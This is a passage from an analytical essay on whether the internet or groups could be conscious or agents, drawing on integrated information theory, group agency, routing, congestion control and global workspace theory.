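Phi also depends on how one divides the system. Balduzzi and Tononi consider four nodes that form two separate couples, with each node copying its partner. The past state of the whole system gives 4 bits of information about its present state. If the parts are the four single nodes, phi is 4 bits, because no node's past gives any information about its own present. If the parts are the two couples, phi is 0, because each couple accounts for 2 bits by itself. The correct value is 0, since nothing connects the couples. Tononi's theory therefore measures phi at the weakest cut, the division that leaves the parts most independent.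 As the number of nodes grows, finding that cut soon becomes impossible in practice. There are 8,191 ways to divide 14 nodes into two groups, and about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide 100.

Even when phi is calculated correctly, systems that work differently can get the same score. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes several two-node systems that all have a phi of 1 bit. In one, a node copies the other's last state. In another, a node's new state shows whether the two old states were different, so the information comes from combining them. The formula can also give a negative number. If A and B always match and never change, the whole's past gives 1 bit about its present, but each node's past gives that same bit about its own present. The formula subtracts the bit once for each node, so phi is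 1 − 2 = −1. Researchers have proposed several other formulas for phi, and the paper shows that these measure different things.

### Twelve minutes of internet traffic

Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, used approximations of phi to study groups of people and then the internet. Their first study covered 68 groups of four who had taken a test of collective intelligence. They calculated phi only from who was talking or typing at each moment. Phi correlated with collective intelligence at 0.40 in groups that spoke face to face and 0.35 in groups that used text chat. In the spoken conversations, phi was highest at a delay of about two seconds, roughly the time it takes to hear a remark and answer it.

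The second study looked at people who had edited 999 important Wikipedia articles in the weeks before each article received a new quality grade. Better articles tended to have editors with higher phi, but the rank correlations were only 0.07 to 0.13. After Engel and Malone controlled for the number of editors and edits, articles with the highest grade no longer differed clearly in phi from those with the lowest.

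For the internet, they used records from a monitor in San Jose, California, on a commercial backbone link, one of the high-capacity lines that carry traffic over long distances. They took one minute of traffic roughly every six months from August 2008 to March 2014, which makes twelve minutes in all. Each minute contained between 10 and 21 million packets, sent by between about 200,000 and 1.7 million machines. The calculation went like this:

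1. Choose 100 machines by starting with one at random, moving to a machine it had sent packets to, and so on, with a 15% chance at each step of going back to the start.
2. Divide the minute into 600 steps of 100 milliseconds, and record whether each machine sent anything during each step.
3. Estimate how well the activity of all 100 machines in one step predicts their activity in the next, and subtract what each machine's own activity predicts about itself.
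4. Repeat this with 100 different samples of machines and average the results.

The time steps were set at 100 milliseconds because phi was highest at that length. A packet also typically takes that long to travel one way across the internet, which suggests that the measure was detecting real exchanges.

Phi rose over the six years with three different ways of following the traffic from machine to machine, with shorter and longer time steps, and with samples of 150 and 200 machines. The growth of the internet can't explain the rise, because the samples were meant to be the same size every year. Engel and Malone conclude that the internet was becoming more complex in a way that combines variety with integration. They add that if the internet is conscious in some sense, one might expect its consciousness to be increasing, and that their results are consistent with this.

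Twelve minutes of data is little evidence for the trend. Taking 100 samples from a minute gives a better picture of that minute, but it doesn't show whether the minute was typical of its year. The monitor's operators also upgraded its hardware between September 2011 and March 2012, and measured phi dropped noticeably. Engel and Malone corrected for this statistically, so the trend combines seven minutes from before the upgrade with five adjusted minutes from after it.

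The data also reduce each machine's state to whether it sent a packet, so a machine streaming a film looks the same as one sending a medical record. They omit replies that didn't travel over the San Jose link.

A more serious problem is how Engel and Malone divided the network. Nobody can check all 6 × 10^29 possible cuts, so they treated every machine as a separate part. They tested this shortcut against the proper calculation in small groups of Wikipedia editors. The shortcut gave higher values, although the two correlated at 0.83. But the same method gives 4 bits to two unconnected couples. If the 100 machines exchanged data only in 50 separate pairs, they could also get a high score without forming a single system. The study therefore can't show whether the internet is one thing, even if every number in it is right.

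The calculation was also unstable. In 67% of cases, it at first gave no value or one that Engel and Malone considered impossible, such as a negative number. They then removed the 5% of machines whose activity varied least and recalculated, repeating this until they got a valid result, which took about two tries on average. Machines that hardly vary have little effect on phi, so this was a reasonable way to fix numerical errors. But a negative value isn't always an error, as the example of the two matching nodes shows. Some of the rejected values may have been correct results for machines that were all doing much the same thing, and rejecting those would make the internet look more integrated than it was.

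Engel and Malone also tried choosing 100 machines at random. Such machines rarely communicate with one another, and as expected, phi showed no significant trend. But when Engel and Malone used only the first 10 million packets of each minute, phi rose more steeply in the random samples than in any of the others, with a coefficient of 7.3 against 3.0 to 3.9. Integration shouldn't grow fastest among machines that hardly interact, so at least part of the trend in that check probably came from something else, such as changes in how active the machines were.

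Finally, Engel and Malone didn't compare their results with a brain by calculating phi for 100 neurons in the same way, and it isn't clear what such a comparison would mean. They found some evidence that machines on one link increasingly sent packets in response to one another, which could be true of a network that is nowhere near being a mind.

### The exclusion postulate

Even a very high phi might not make humanity and its machines conscious. Tononi's theory includes an exclusion postulate, which says that when several systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. A person overlaps with any group they belong to, so if the person has the higher phi, the group is not conscious. In his January 2014 *Scientific American* essay "Is Consciousness Universal?", Koch applies this to the United States and concludes that each American is conscious but the population as a whole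 is not.

Tononi and Koch base the postulate on the idea that every experience is definite, meaning that it has the contents it has, no more and no less. The postulate also keeps the theory from implying that every system with some phi is conscious. If that were so, your brain, your brain without one neuron, and you together with the person you are talking to might all be separate subjects.

But the postulate is open to Schwitzgebel's objection to anti-nesting rules, that they allow a change outside your brain to make you unconscious. Engel and Malone imagine a future democracy whose citizens are so closely connected online that its phi approaches that of a single person. Suppose one more vote raises the democracy's phi above that of its citizens. The democracy would become conscious and all the citizens would lose consciousness. This could happen to a citizen a thousand miles away without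 any change in their brain, and they would presumably keep talking and might insist that they felt fine. If the connections then weakened slightly, the citizens would become conscious again.

A defender could be right that this will never happen because a human brain has far more phi than any group, but that doesn't make the rule more believable. It seems absurd that a stranger's vote could end the pain of your toothache while leaving your tooth, nerves and complaints as they were. Engel and Malone suggest weakening the postulate or dropping it, so that conscious people could also be parts of a conscious group.

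Kramer argues in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that the postulate doesn't follow from the observation behind it. When several people watch the same scene, each has a definite experience of it. A group's experience could be just as definite if it combined what its members saw into something none of them experienced alone. Kramer is right that there can be more than one experiencer even if each experience is definite. But this doesn't show that the group is one of them, and giving up the postulate brings back the difficulty about overlapping subjects.

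The postulate matters much less if the network consists only of machines. Computers and cables don't have people as parts, so no human's phi could exclude theirs. The network's phi would instead be compared with that of the computers and chips inside it. Koch could therefore deny in his 2014 essay that the United States is conscious and still call a conscious internet conceivable.

### Do real groups have much phi?

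The philosopher Christian List thinks existing groups would fall short of consciousness even without the exclusion postulate. He accepts that companies and courts are agents, and that they can be aware of things in the sense of having and using information. His own university even has something like sleep, since it shuts down for the holidays and becomes active only in an emergency. But List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues that there is probably nothing, or almost nothing, it is like to be such a group, because its phi would be far below that of a mouse's brain. He gives three reasons.

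The first is that large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units. A company's departments depend more on what happens inside them than on each other, so the company is easy to divide along departmental lines. Kramer replies that this is true of some groups but not others. Football players have to respond to their whole team to move the ball up the field, and soldiers in a platoon constantly tell one another where the enemy is. Even a company's departments have to combine what they know when the company acts as a whole.

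List's second reason is that if a random process replaced some members of a board of directors, the rest would still function reasonably well, because they are rational people with robust procedures. Kramer doubts this and gives the example of a doubles pair in tennis. If one player started moving at random, the other would have to cover the entire court.

The third reason is close to Chalmers's objection that a group's abilities come mostly from its members and only slightly from the links between them. Kramer points to couples who rely on each other to remember different things, and to brainstorming sessions where the good idea comes from connecting two people's suggestions.

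Kramer's examples show that some small groups are much more integrated than a government department. But he counts only information relevant to the group's task, such as the enemy's position, whereas phi covers everything that affects a system's next state, including the enormous amount that goes on inside each soldier's brain and never reaches the radio. A platoon may be very well integrated for finding the enemy and still have an easy cut between any two soldiers. Kramer expects the links between people to be "noisier and slower" than those inside a brain, and thinks that a group's consciousness would probably come and go with its tasks.

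Neither philosopher calculates phi for a real group, so List's comparison with a mouse is an informed guess. The comparison assumes only part of Tononi's theory, that high phi is necessary for much consciousness. List cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described a system that would have a very high phi even though it does nothing except difficult but mechanical arithmetic. This example is a problem for the view that high phi is enough for consciousness, but List doesn't rely on that view.

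The internet looks like a weaker candidate for group consciousness than a platoon on either account. It is easier to divide than most organisations, and its users have no shared task that would require them to combine what they know. Kramer's argument gives more support to the idea that small online teams could have some group consciousness.

### Koch's change of mind

Koch is the best-known scientist to have taken a conscious internet seriously, and people still quote his 2012 remark to Slate that it might already feel like something to be the internet. He went further in his book of that year, where he saw no reason why a "web of hypertrophied consciousness" shouldn't spread to other planets and eventually through the galaxy, if humanity avoided nuclear war and environmental collapse. The Marginalian's *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable* (2012) quotes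 the passage.

By January 2014 he was more cautious. He told readers of Scientific American that it was conceivable that the internet feels like something, but "completely speculative".

The larger change came when he applied the theory to computer hardware. Koch's *Proust among the Machines* (2019) reports that the transistors and wires of programmable digital computers have a tiny phi, whatever software they run. A computer that simulated a human brain perfectly would feel no more than one that calculated taxes, for much the same reason that Searle's simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar. A later revision of the article, *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?* in Scientific American, praises the abilities of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude but reaches the same conclusion.

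His most recent statement on the subject is in Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch* (2026), an interview from September. He says that the digital machines running in the cloud are not conscious and "will never feel like anything". He makes an exception for neuromorphic computers, whose circuits physically imitate those of a brain, and suspects that quantum computers might be conscious too. He also rejects the idea that people form a larger mind by communicating. He told his two interviewers that all three of them were conscious, but that "there isn't an uber-consciousness" and their integrated information as a group would be zero.

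A phi of zero is surely too low for the three men, since they were responding to one another and Engel and Malone got positive values from conversations like theirs. List's view that a group has a small phi is more plausible, and Koch doesn't need the group's phi to be zero, given the exclusion postulate.

His verdict on computers also doesn't automatically apply to a network of them. In the example of the two nodes that copy each other, neither node has any phi alone, but together they have 2 bits. A network of computers could in principle have more phi than any computer in it, but the machines' next states would have to depend heavily on one another, and most computers online spend most of their time on their own work. Koch didn't discuss the internet as a whole in the 2026 interview, but it is hard to see how he could still think today's internet feels like something. Nautilus' *What Counts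 as Consciousness*, an interview about his 2024 memoir, already listed the conscious internet among the speculative ideas he had toyed with over the years.

After experiences with psychedelic drugs, Koch came to believe in a cosmic consciousness larger than any person, in which individual minds are like whirlpools in an ocean. But this consciousness would have existed before computers, and linking people together doesn't create it, so his belief doesn't support the idea of a planetary mind made by the internet.

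### Distance and delay

Nobody can yet calculate phi for the internet, but there are simpler ways to judge how closely its parts work together. One is to compare how long they have to wait for one another. The longest distance between two places on Earth's surface is about 20,000 kilometres, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second:

20,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.1 seconds, or 100 milliseconds

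Real cables don't follow the shortest route, and equipment along the way adds more delay. At 10 metres per second, a reasonable speed for a fibre between distant brain regions, a signal travels 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. A signal therefore takes about ten times as long to cross the internet as to cross a brain, although the internet is 200 million times as wide.

Unless Clark is right that consciousness needs very fast synchrony, a factor of ten doesn't sound fatal. What matters more is how much each part can do before it hears from the others:

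| | One-way delay | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in distant parts of a brain | About 10 ms | A neuron that fires 100 times a second fires once |
| Computers on opposite sides of the Earth | At least 100 ms | A 3-gigahertz processor goes through 300 million cycles |
| People on opposite sides of the Earth | At least 100 ms | A listener has hardly begun to think of an answer |

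A neuron does little in the time a signal takes to cross the brain, but a processor can finish an entire job before a signal arrives from the other side of the world. Engineers therefore design programs to wait for distant machines as little as possible, and they keep copies of popular pages and films near the people who want them. This makes the internet faster, but it also makes its regions less dependent on one another.

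The delay hardly matters for people. In the conversations Engel and Malone recorded, phi was highest at two seconds, twenty times as long as a signal takes to cross half the globe. So if humanity and its machines together aren't integrated enough to be one mind, distance isn't the main reason.

### Links that run one way

Heylighen and Bollen compared the web's links to associations in a brain, but following links doesn't lead from every page to every other. Around 1999, the computer scientist Andrei Broder and his colleagues mapped about 200 million pages. Only 28% belonged to a central core in which every page could be reached from any other. About a fifth of the pages led into the core but couldn't be reached from it, and another fifth could be reached from it but didn't lead back. A path led from one randomly chosen page to another only about a quarter of the time. In a much larger crawl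 from 2012, Robert Meusel and his colleagues found that the core had grown to about half of all pages.

List, following Tononi and Koch, explains that a system in which each layer only feeds the next has low or zero phi, because the earlier layers never depend on the later ones. Feedback loops raise phi, so the core is the only promising part of the web on this measure.

Even there, a link doesn't make one page depend on another. If somebody edits a page about dogs, a page about cats that links to it stays the same until a person or program edits it too. A web of fixed pages is therefore more like the two nodes that copy themselves than the two that copy each other, however many links it has.

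### Cutting the network

Governments have partly divided the internet. China had about 1.1 billion internet users in 2025, more than any other country, and its filters keep most of them away from Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and many foreign news sites. They use Chinese services instead. People on the two sides still trade, exchange research and read some of each other's pages, but for everyday purposes each side works without the other. The boundary between them is an obvious place to look for a weak connection between two large parts of the network.

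Some governments go further and disconnect almost everyone. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran restricted access so severely that its traffic fell to about 3% of its level a week earlier, according to the network company Cloudflare. Some domestic services kept working on Iran's national network. At the end of September 2025, the Taliban shut down the internet across Afghanistan, a country of more than 40 million people, for about two days. The shutdown seriously disrupted banks, airports and aid agencies there, but most internet users elsewhere would not have noticed it without seeing the news.

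These shutdowns do not properly measure phi. Afghanistan is a tiny part of the network, and it is always easy to find a small part that the rest can do without. List's version of the calculation allows for this by accounting for the size of the smaller part. People in a disconnected country also suffer badly because they depend on the rest of the world, but they depend largely on particular relatives, customers and suppliers. A government that divides the internet interrupts many separate relationships while most others continue, which is different from changing one patient's experience by dividing a brain.

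The internet was designed so that a network that loses its outside connections can keep serving the machines inside it. This is an excellent quality in a communications system, and it requires that the parts not depend much on one another.

The most tightly integrated machines online are probably those inside individual data centres. Thousands of chips may work together to train a large language model, and they have to combine their results before starting each new step. If one fails, the others often have to stop. Losing the rest of the internet would matter much less, because a training run that already has its data can continue without it.

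## Whether it has a model of itself and goals of its own

A loosely connected system could still act as a unit if one part kept track of the whole and steered the other parts accordingly. A government does this for a country, though most of its citizens never meet. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly made something similar the mark of his highest level, predicting that a conscious network would develop "an active and controlling map of itself".

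### Kelly's map

Kelly's map would probably be spread across the network and would change in real time. It would mark what was inside and outside the system, and it would contain a smaller map of itself. He got the idea from the mirror tests psychologists give babies and apes. He reasoned that an infant must have some representation of itself before it can recognise its reflection, even if it isn't aware of having one.

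His test is to change the map and see whether the rest of the system changes too. If the machines then behave differently, the map is at least controlling something. A wall chart of the network fails this test, because redrawing it doesn't reroute any packets.

He had been less hopeful about finding a self in the network in his 1994 book *Out of Control*. In a passage quoted in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, he wrote that the global mind would have no central "I" and that people would search for one forever. The two views are compatible, because a distributed map doesn't need a center.

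Several existing systems look a little like the map he described:

| | How much of the whole it covers | Who or what uses it | What it steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing tables | Nearly every block of addresses, but only as seen from one place | Routers, the machines that direct traffic | The next step of each packet's journey |
| Domain name system | Registered names and their addresses, divided among many servers | Programs that open websites or send email | Which machine a name leads to |
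| Search indexes | The pages that one company's software has found and kept | People, and chatbots that search for them | What people read and, indirectly, what authors write |
| Traffic measurements | Samples from particular links | Researchers and network operators | Nothing directly, though operators use them to plan repairs and upgrades |

Routing tables are the closest thing the internet has to a model of itself. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which announce to their neighbours the blocks of addresses they can reach. *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024) puts the number of announced blocks at about 941,000. A router with a full table has a route to almost all of them, but the table can still leave out most of the links between other networks, just as directions from your house to every town in the country can leave out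 most of the roads between those towns.

The same paper illustrates this with an imaginary internet of six networks. The routes seen from network 1 reveal every link except those between networks 3 and 4 and between 5 and 6. From network 5, a different pair of links is missing. Combining the routes seen from 5 and 6 reveals all the links. On the real internet, two public projects, RouteViews and the RIPE Routing Information Service, collect routes from many places so that researchers can combine them. Even their data is incomplete, according to *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025), because they record only the routes that reach their vantage points.

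Pakistan Telecom had already carried out a version of Kelly's test a few months before he proposed it. In February 2008, it tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, and for about two hours routers in much of the world sent YouTube's visitors to Pakistan. The domain name system was tested in October 2016, when attackers flooded Dyn with traffic. Dyn looked up addresses for Twitter, Netflix and many other sites, and people couldn't reach them even though the sites' own machines were working.

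So two of the internet's maps pass Kelly's test, but road signs would too. Turning a sign around sends drivers the wrong way, and nobody concludes from this that the road network has a model of itself. The test can identify a map that controls something, but a self-model must also represent the whole and guide what the whole does. In the YouTube case, the false entries affected traffic to one company, and it was engineers who noticed and fixed the problem.

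Routing includes a rudimentary version of the "sense of 'otherness'" that Kelly predicted. Each network has a number, and its routers automatically reject any route that already contains that number, because packets following it would loop. But the "self" in this rule is one network among tens of thousands, and the rest of the internet counts as other.

A search index fails as a self-model for a different reason. If Google's index lost half its pages tomorrow, people would read different pages, but routers would deliver packets as before.

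Traffic measurements cover the least. The MAWI group in Japan publishes 15 minutes of traffic a day from one link, or about 1% of what crosses it. *Impact of Evolving Protocols and COVID-19 on Internet Traffic Shares* (2022) combined those recordings with others from a link between New York and São Paulo. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle explain in *Mathematics and the Internet* that the internet has no central authority and no built-in support for measurement by outsiders, so researchers use tools designed for other purposes. A popular one, traceroute, lists the addresses a packet passes through, but one router can have several addresses and so appear as several machines. Some equipment also hides the physical network behind it, which can make an entire region look like one machine with an enormous number of connections.

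In 2000, physicists concluded from maps made this way that the internet depended on a few giant hubs and would fall apart if somebody attacked them. Willinger and colleagues call this a myth, and say that such hubs make no engineering sense in the core of the network because a router can process only a limited number of packets at once. This was an accidental version of Kelly's test, since the internet kept delivering packets during the decade or so when the best-known picture of it was badly wrong.

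### What makes a group an agent

A system could have a perfect map of itself and no aims at all. Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what more it would need in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their three conditions. An agent has:

- representations of how things are, which play the part of beliefs
- motivations, which encode how it would like things to be
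- the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both

An airline, for example, forecasts how many people will fly, aims to make a profit, and buys aircraft accordingly. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit take the conditions to be sufficient as well as necessary for agency. The conditions don't include feelings, and Pettit, in *Consciousness Incorporated*, treats it as a separate question whether a group agent is also conscious.

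List argues that the airline's aims are more than a way of talking about its managers, because we are provisionally entitled to believe in whatever our best explanations can't do without. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. Attributing a goal to all the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, by contrast, doesn't help explain anything. Cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent either. When villagers join forces to provide something they all need, List says, the agents are still the individual villagers.

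The internet does badly on this test. We can explain why a video reached your phone by your wish to see it, some companies' wish to make money and the rules the machines follow. Adding a wish of the internet's own explains nothing further. List allows that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply, so the fact that internet users want different things doesn't by itself rule out the internet being a group agent.

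### Three directors and a contradiction

Disagreement does create a problem that every group agent has to solve. Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should launch a product only if the product is safe (p) and people will buy it (q).

| | p: it is safe | q: people will buy it | p and q: launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
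| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the company adopts the majority's view on every question, it will hold that the product is safe, that people will buy it, and that these are not both true. This is called the discursive dilemma. The company can't act on its beliefs, because two of them support a launch and the third rules it out.

The directors need a way to resolve the inconsistency. If they vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows, the company launches the product although two of its three directors oppose it. If they vote only on the launch, the company drops the product without an agreed reason. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and still guarantee complete and consistent answers whatever the members think.

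The first procedure can even give the company a view that nobody in it holds, which is a very clear case of a group with a view of its own. If there is a third requirement, that the company can afford the launch (r), and each director doubts a different one of the three, then every requirement passes by two votes to one. The company is therefore committed to the launch, even though every director thinks it is a mistake.

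The internet has no procedure like this for most of its content. One website can publish that a vaccine is safe and another that it isn't, and both can stay online for twenty years. A search engine may rank one above the other, but it doesn't have to remove either. Wikipedia looks more like an agent than the web does, partly because its editors have to settle on one text for each article, but their decisions apply only to Wikipedia.

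Domain names are an exception, because two owners can't both have the same one. Somebody has to decide who gets it, and the decision has to hold everywhere. ICANN, a non-profit company in California, coordinates the top of the naming system. It has a board, a budget and a mission, so it is a plausible group agent, though its job is narrow.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, is a plausible agent too. It decides by "rough consensus", in which the chair of a discussion judges, without counting votes, whether the group has dealt with the objections. The IETF can therefore reach a position and publish it, but it can't make anybody follow it. In the 1990s it published a new addressing system, IPv6, because the old one was going to run out of addresses, but much of the internet still uses the old one. A company's board can order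 its departments to change their equipment, and a state can fine people who break its laws, but the IETF depends on the owners of thousands of networks deciding that its standards are worth the trouble of adopting.

### Does the internet regulate itself?

Kelly's case for autonomy is based on feedback among the machines, not on boards or votes. He thought this feedback might already amount to a low degree of self-government, and congestion control is the best example.

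In October 1986 the internet had the first of several "congestion collapses". Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, reports that the data rate between two sites 400 yards apart in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. When the network was busy, packets took longer to arrive. The sending computers treated late packets as lost and sent them again, which made the network busier.

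He and his colleague Mike Karels changed the software in the sending computers so that it would slow down when packets went missing. Allman, Paxson and Blanton (2009), in *TCP Congestion Control*, give the later standard, which works roughly like this:

1. The sender keeps a number called the congestion window, which limits how much data it can have on the way at once. It starts with a few packets at most.
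2. Each time the receiver confirms that a packet has arrived, the window grows by one packet. It therefore doubles with each round trip.
3. Once the window reaches a certain threshold, it grows by only about one packet per round trip.
4. If one packet goes missing but later ones are still arriving, the sender resends it, cuts the window to about half and resumes the slow growth.
5. If no confirmation arrives before a timer runs out, the sender goes back to a window of one packet. It then doubles the window until it reaches half of the amount that was on the way when the trouble began, and grows slowly after that.

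Suppose the window starts at 1 and the threshold is 8. The window grows to 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 and so on. At 16, a packet goes missing. If later packets are getting through, the sender drops the window to 8 and continues to 9 and 10. If nothing is getting through, it starts again with 1, 2, 4, 8, 9. Many computers now use newer methods that speed up and slow down differently, but these still run mainly on the sending machines.

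Millions of computers that have never exchanged a message with one another share crowded links without bringing them to a halt, and nobody allocates the capacity. Kelly understandably compared this to a beehive, where thousands of bees fanning their wings together control a temperature that no single bee could.

But avoiding collapse is an effect of what the senders do, and there is little reason to call it a goal of the internet. Each congestion window concerns one connection, and no machine stores a figure for how congested the whole internet is or a target for how congested it should be. Jacobson points out that the network can't signal to a sender that it is using less than its fair share, because it keeps no record of who is using what. If you and a stranger are each using half of a link and the stranger stops, the stranger's half stays idle until your computer tries sending more and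 finds that no data is lost.

(No bee has a target for the whole hive either, as far as anyone knows, so this can't be the entire answer to Kelly. The difference is that a colony which let its young overheat would leave fewer descendants, so it makes sense to say that the fanning is for the colony's benefit.)

A system with a goal also tends to find another way when the first one fails. A thirsty rabbit that finds one stream dry will look for another. In 1986 the internet's existing rules made congestion worse, and the network didn't find its own way out. Two people noticed the problem, worked out the cause and rewrote the software. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* adds that only the computers at the edges had to change, not anything inside the network. Under the current standard, senders must not be more aggressive than the rules allow, but a programmer can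 ignore this and would often get faster downloads while slowing other people's.

Recovery from faults is similar. When an undersea cable breaks, routers withdraw the routes that used it and switch to others, often before anyone has noticed, though a ship's crew still has to repair the cable. Routers also use only the routes that their owners' contracts permit. In October 2005 the network company Level 3 stopped exchanging traffic directly with its rival Cogent in a dispute over payment. For about three days some customers of each company couldn't reach customers of the other, even though many other networks had connections to both. This suggests that the Internet as a whole doesn't aim to keep everyone connected. The outage is better explained by each company wanting better terms.

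### Bursts of traffic

Kelly's other evidence for autonomy was that internet traffic had become scale-free. Telephone calls arrive at random, so busy and quiet seconds mostly cancel out over a few minutes. Internet traffic comes in bursts that still show up over longer periods.

Smith (2008), in *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic*, reviews the research, including how to measure this. The usual measure is the Hurst exponent, H, which is 0.5 for traffic with no lasting pattern and approaches 1 as the bursts become more persistent. If one averages the traffic over blocks of m seconds, the variance of the averages shrinks in proportion to

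1 / m^(2 − 2H)

When the Hurst parameter, H, is 0.5, averaging traffic over 100 seconds cuts the variance to a hundredth. Internet traffic typically has an H of about 0.8, and the same averaging cuts its variance only to about a sixth, so engineers can't plan for an average day the way telephone companies could.

Kelly named Smith as one of the researchers who had noticed the change, and suggested that it might be evidence of "an elevated degree of autonomy". Smith favours a more ordinary explanation, that the bursts come from what people want to download. Most of the files are small, but a few are enormous and keep a link busy for a long time. If many people switch between downloading and doing nothing, and the lengths of their downloads follow a power law with exponent α, the theory predicts that H = (3 − α) / 2. Web files had an exponent of about 1.2, which gives an H of 0.9. Smith calls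 this the only empirically validated theory of the three he discusses.

Some evidence supports Kelly. *Self-Similar Traffic Originating in the Transport Layer* describes a simulation in which bursts of this kind appeared even though very large files were rare, apparently because of the feedback in congestion control. If real traffic worked this way, the machines would be producing the pattern among themselves. But Smith concludes that congestion control is probably important only over short periods, and that over longer ones it may at most pass on bursts that began elsewhere. Kelly also wrote that researchers had "detected" strange attractors and stable periodic orbits in the traffic, and he took both as signs of self-government, but according to Smith's review those results came from simulations.

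Even if the congestion-control theory were completely right, it would show only that the machines affect one another, which nobody doubts. Kelly predicted that scale-free patterns would increase within a decade. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Weighted PALU Model for Internet Traffic Networks* (2026) finds a stable pattern of a related kind in Japanese traffic, where most machines exchange data with few others and a few machines exchange data with a great many. This shows that such patterns still exist, but not that they have increased, and it has no obvious bearing on whether anything is governing itself.

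A message that nobody had sent would be much better evidence, and Kelly thought there might be some. In 2002, researchers examined about 300 million packets and found that a very small share were malformed. They attributed most of these to hackers and software faults but couldn't explain about 5%. Kelly wondered whether an unexplained packet could be "an emergent signal". That is possible, but an untraced fault is far more likely, and he gives no way to tell the two apart.

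### The platforms

When Kelly looked for the part of the network that learns, he turned from packets to Google, Amazon, Yahoo and Microsoft. He combined them into a single organ, "el Goog", which he said seeks energy, attracts money and defends itself against viruses. He thought that becoming our bank would be one sign of its success.

He was looking in a better place, because each of these companies easily meets List and Pettit's conditions. It has accounts, forecasts and a strategy, and it can act on them, for example by buying a power station. It also has a board that can settle the kind of contradiction the three directors ran into. At least one of the companies, Google, also has something close to Kelly's map. B4, the private network between Google's data centres, uses central control software that keeps a map of the links and the demand for them, and divides up the capacity accordingly.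 Corrupting that map could disrupt traffic across the whole private network. The software uses the map to control the network as a whole, and it does so in service of Google's own aims.

But it is a map of Google's network, and el Goog is several companies that compete for the same advertisers, engineers and electricity. Yahoo, which Kelly counted as part of the organ, lost most of its searches to Google. Parts of a single animal don't usually compete in this way. Explaining what happened requires Google's aims and Yahoo's aims, and a third set belonging to both of them together adds nothing. Similarly, two people playing chess don't form a third player with aims of its own.

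A company's agency also depends on people at least as much as on machines. Make's *Global SuperOrganism* (2008) reprinted part of Kelly's essay, and a reader called Pat commented that Kelly's stages were in the wrong order and that smartness should come before autonomy. Pat's order fits the platforms well. Google's spelling corrector was smart in 2008, but it was the company that decided to build it and to pay for it with advertising.

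The evidence favours several large rival agents online over a single planetary one. Governments count as agents too, whether or not they are conscious.

### Brains don't have a boss either

Defenders of the global brain have a good reply to some of this. Heylighen says that people who look for a controller in the network make the same mistake about themselves when they imagine a little person inside the head who watches what is going on and gives the orders. He describes the brain as a network of neurons in which many processes run at once, sometimes supporting one another and sometimes competing for attention. Competition and the lack of a centre therefore can't rule out a mind, because they would rule out human minds too.

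Some neuroscientists agree with Kelly about the brain. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, Tom James argues that explaining behaviour by a central controller just puts a person inside the brain and leaves the behaviour unexplained. He describes a robot that seems to make strategic decisions but has no system for making them, and suggests that the same could be true of us. This example also weakens Kelly's case, because if a machine can look strategic without deciding anything, then traffic that looks self-governing is weak evidence of a self.

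Heylighen is right that an agent doesn't need a central decider, and List and Pettit's conditions don't require one. But an agent does need some way for its competing parts to arrive at one course of action. A leech has no central decider, yet it has to choose between swimming and crawling, because it can't do one with its front half and the other with its back half. Its body has a chain of nerve clusters, and each cluster signals to the others and adjusts to the signals it gets back, until they all settle on the same movement.

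The internet rarely has to settle on a single course of action, as the leech does. Google can pursue one plan while Amazon pursues another, and two countries can use the same cables to plan a war against each other. Because the parts don't have to agree, they have developed few ways of doing so, and those mostly concern matters such as who owns a name. Heylighen himself says the global brain should be thought of as a process, not "a static agent". That makes his view easier to defend, but a process can explore possibilities and bring people together without having goals of its own.

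## What theories of consciousness imply for the internet

A system without aims of its own might still have experiences. Whether the internet could have them depends on what consciousness requires, and scientists have several rival theories about this besides the one that measures phi. They developed these theories to explain why people consciously see some things and miss others, but most of the theories describe a kind of organisation that one can also look for in the internet.

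### A stage with limited room

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, starts from the fact that specialised systems do much of the brain's work. Some recognise faces, others guide the hand, and they can all run at once without your noticing. According to the theory, you become conscious of something when it wins a competition for a small shared workspace, which makes it available to all of these systems. For example, if you hear your name across a noisy room, you can turn round, answer, remember it later or wonder who is talking about you.

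Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, break the theory down into four conditions of increasing strength:

1. The system has specialised parts, or modules, that can work in parallel.
2. It has a workspace that holds less than the modules can supply, so something has to select what gets in.
3. Every module can use what is in the workspace, including the modules that handle incoming information.
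4. The state of the system affects what gets in next, so it can consult one module after another to carry out a complex task.

Their example of the fourth is planning a dinner party. The planner looks in the fridge, searches their memory, and imagines how the food will taste and how the guests will get on, while the goal stays in the workspace.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues added "ignition" to the theory. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, activity representing it suddenly spreads across a wide network of neurons. Ignition is all-or-nothing, so in their version of the theory a particular sight can't be slightly conscious.

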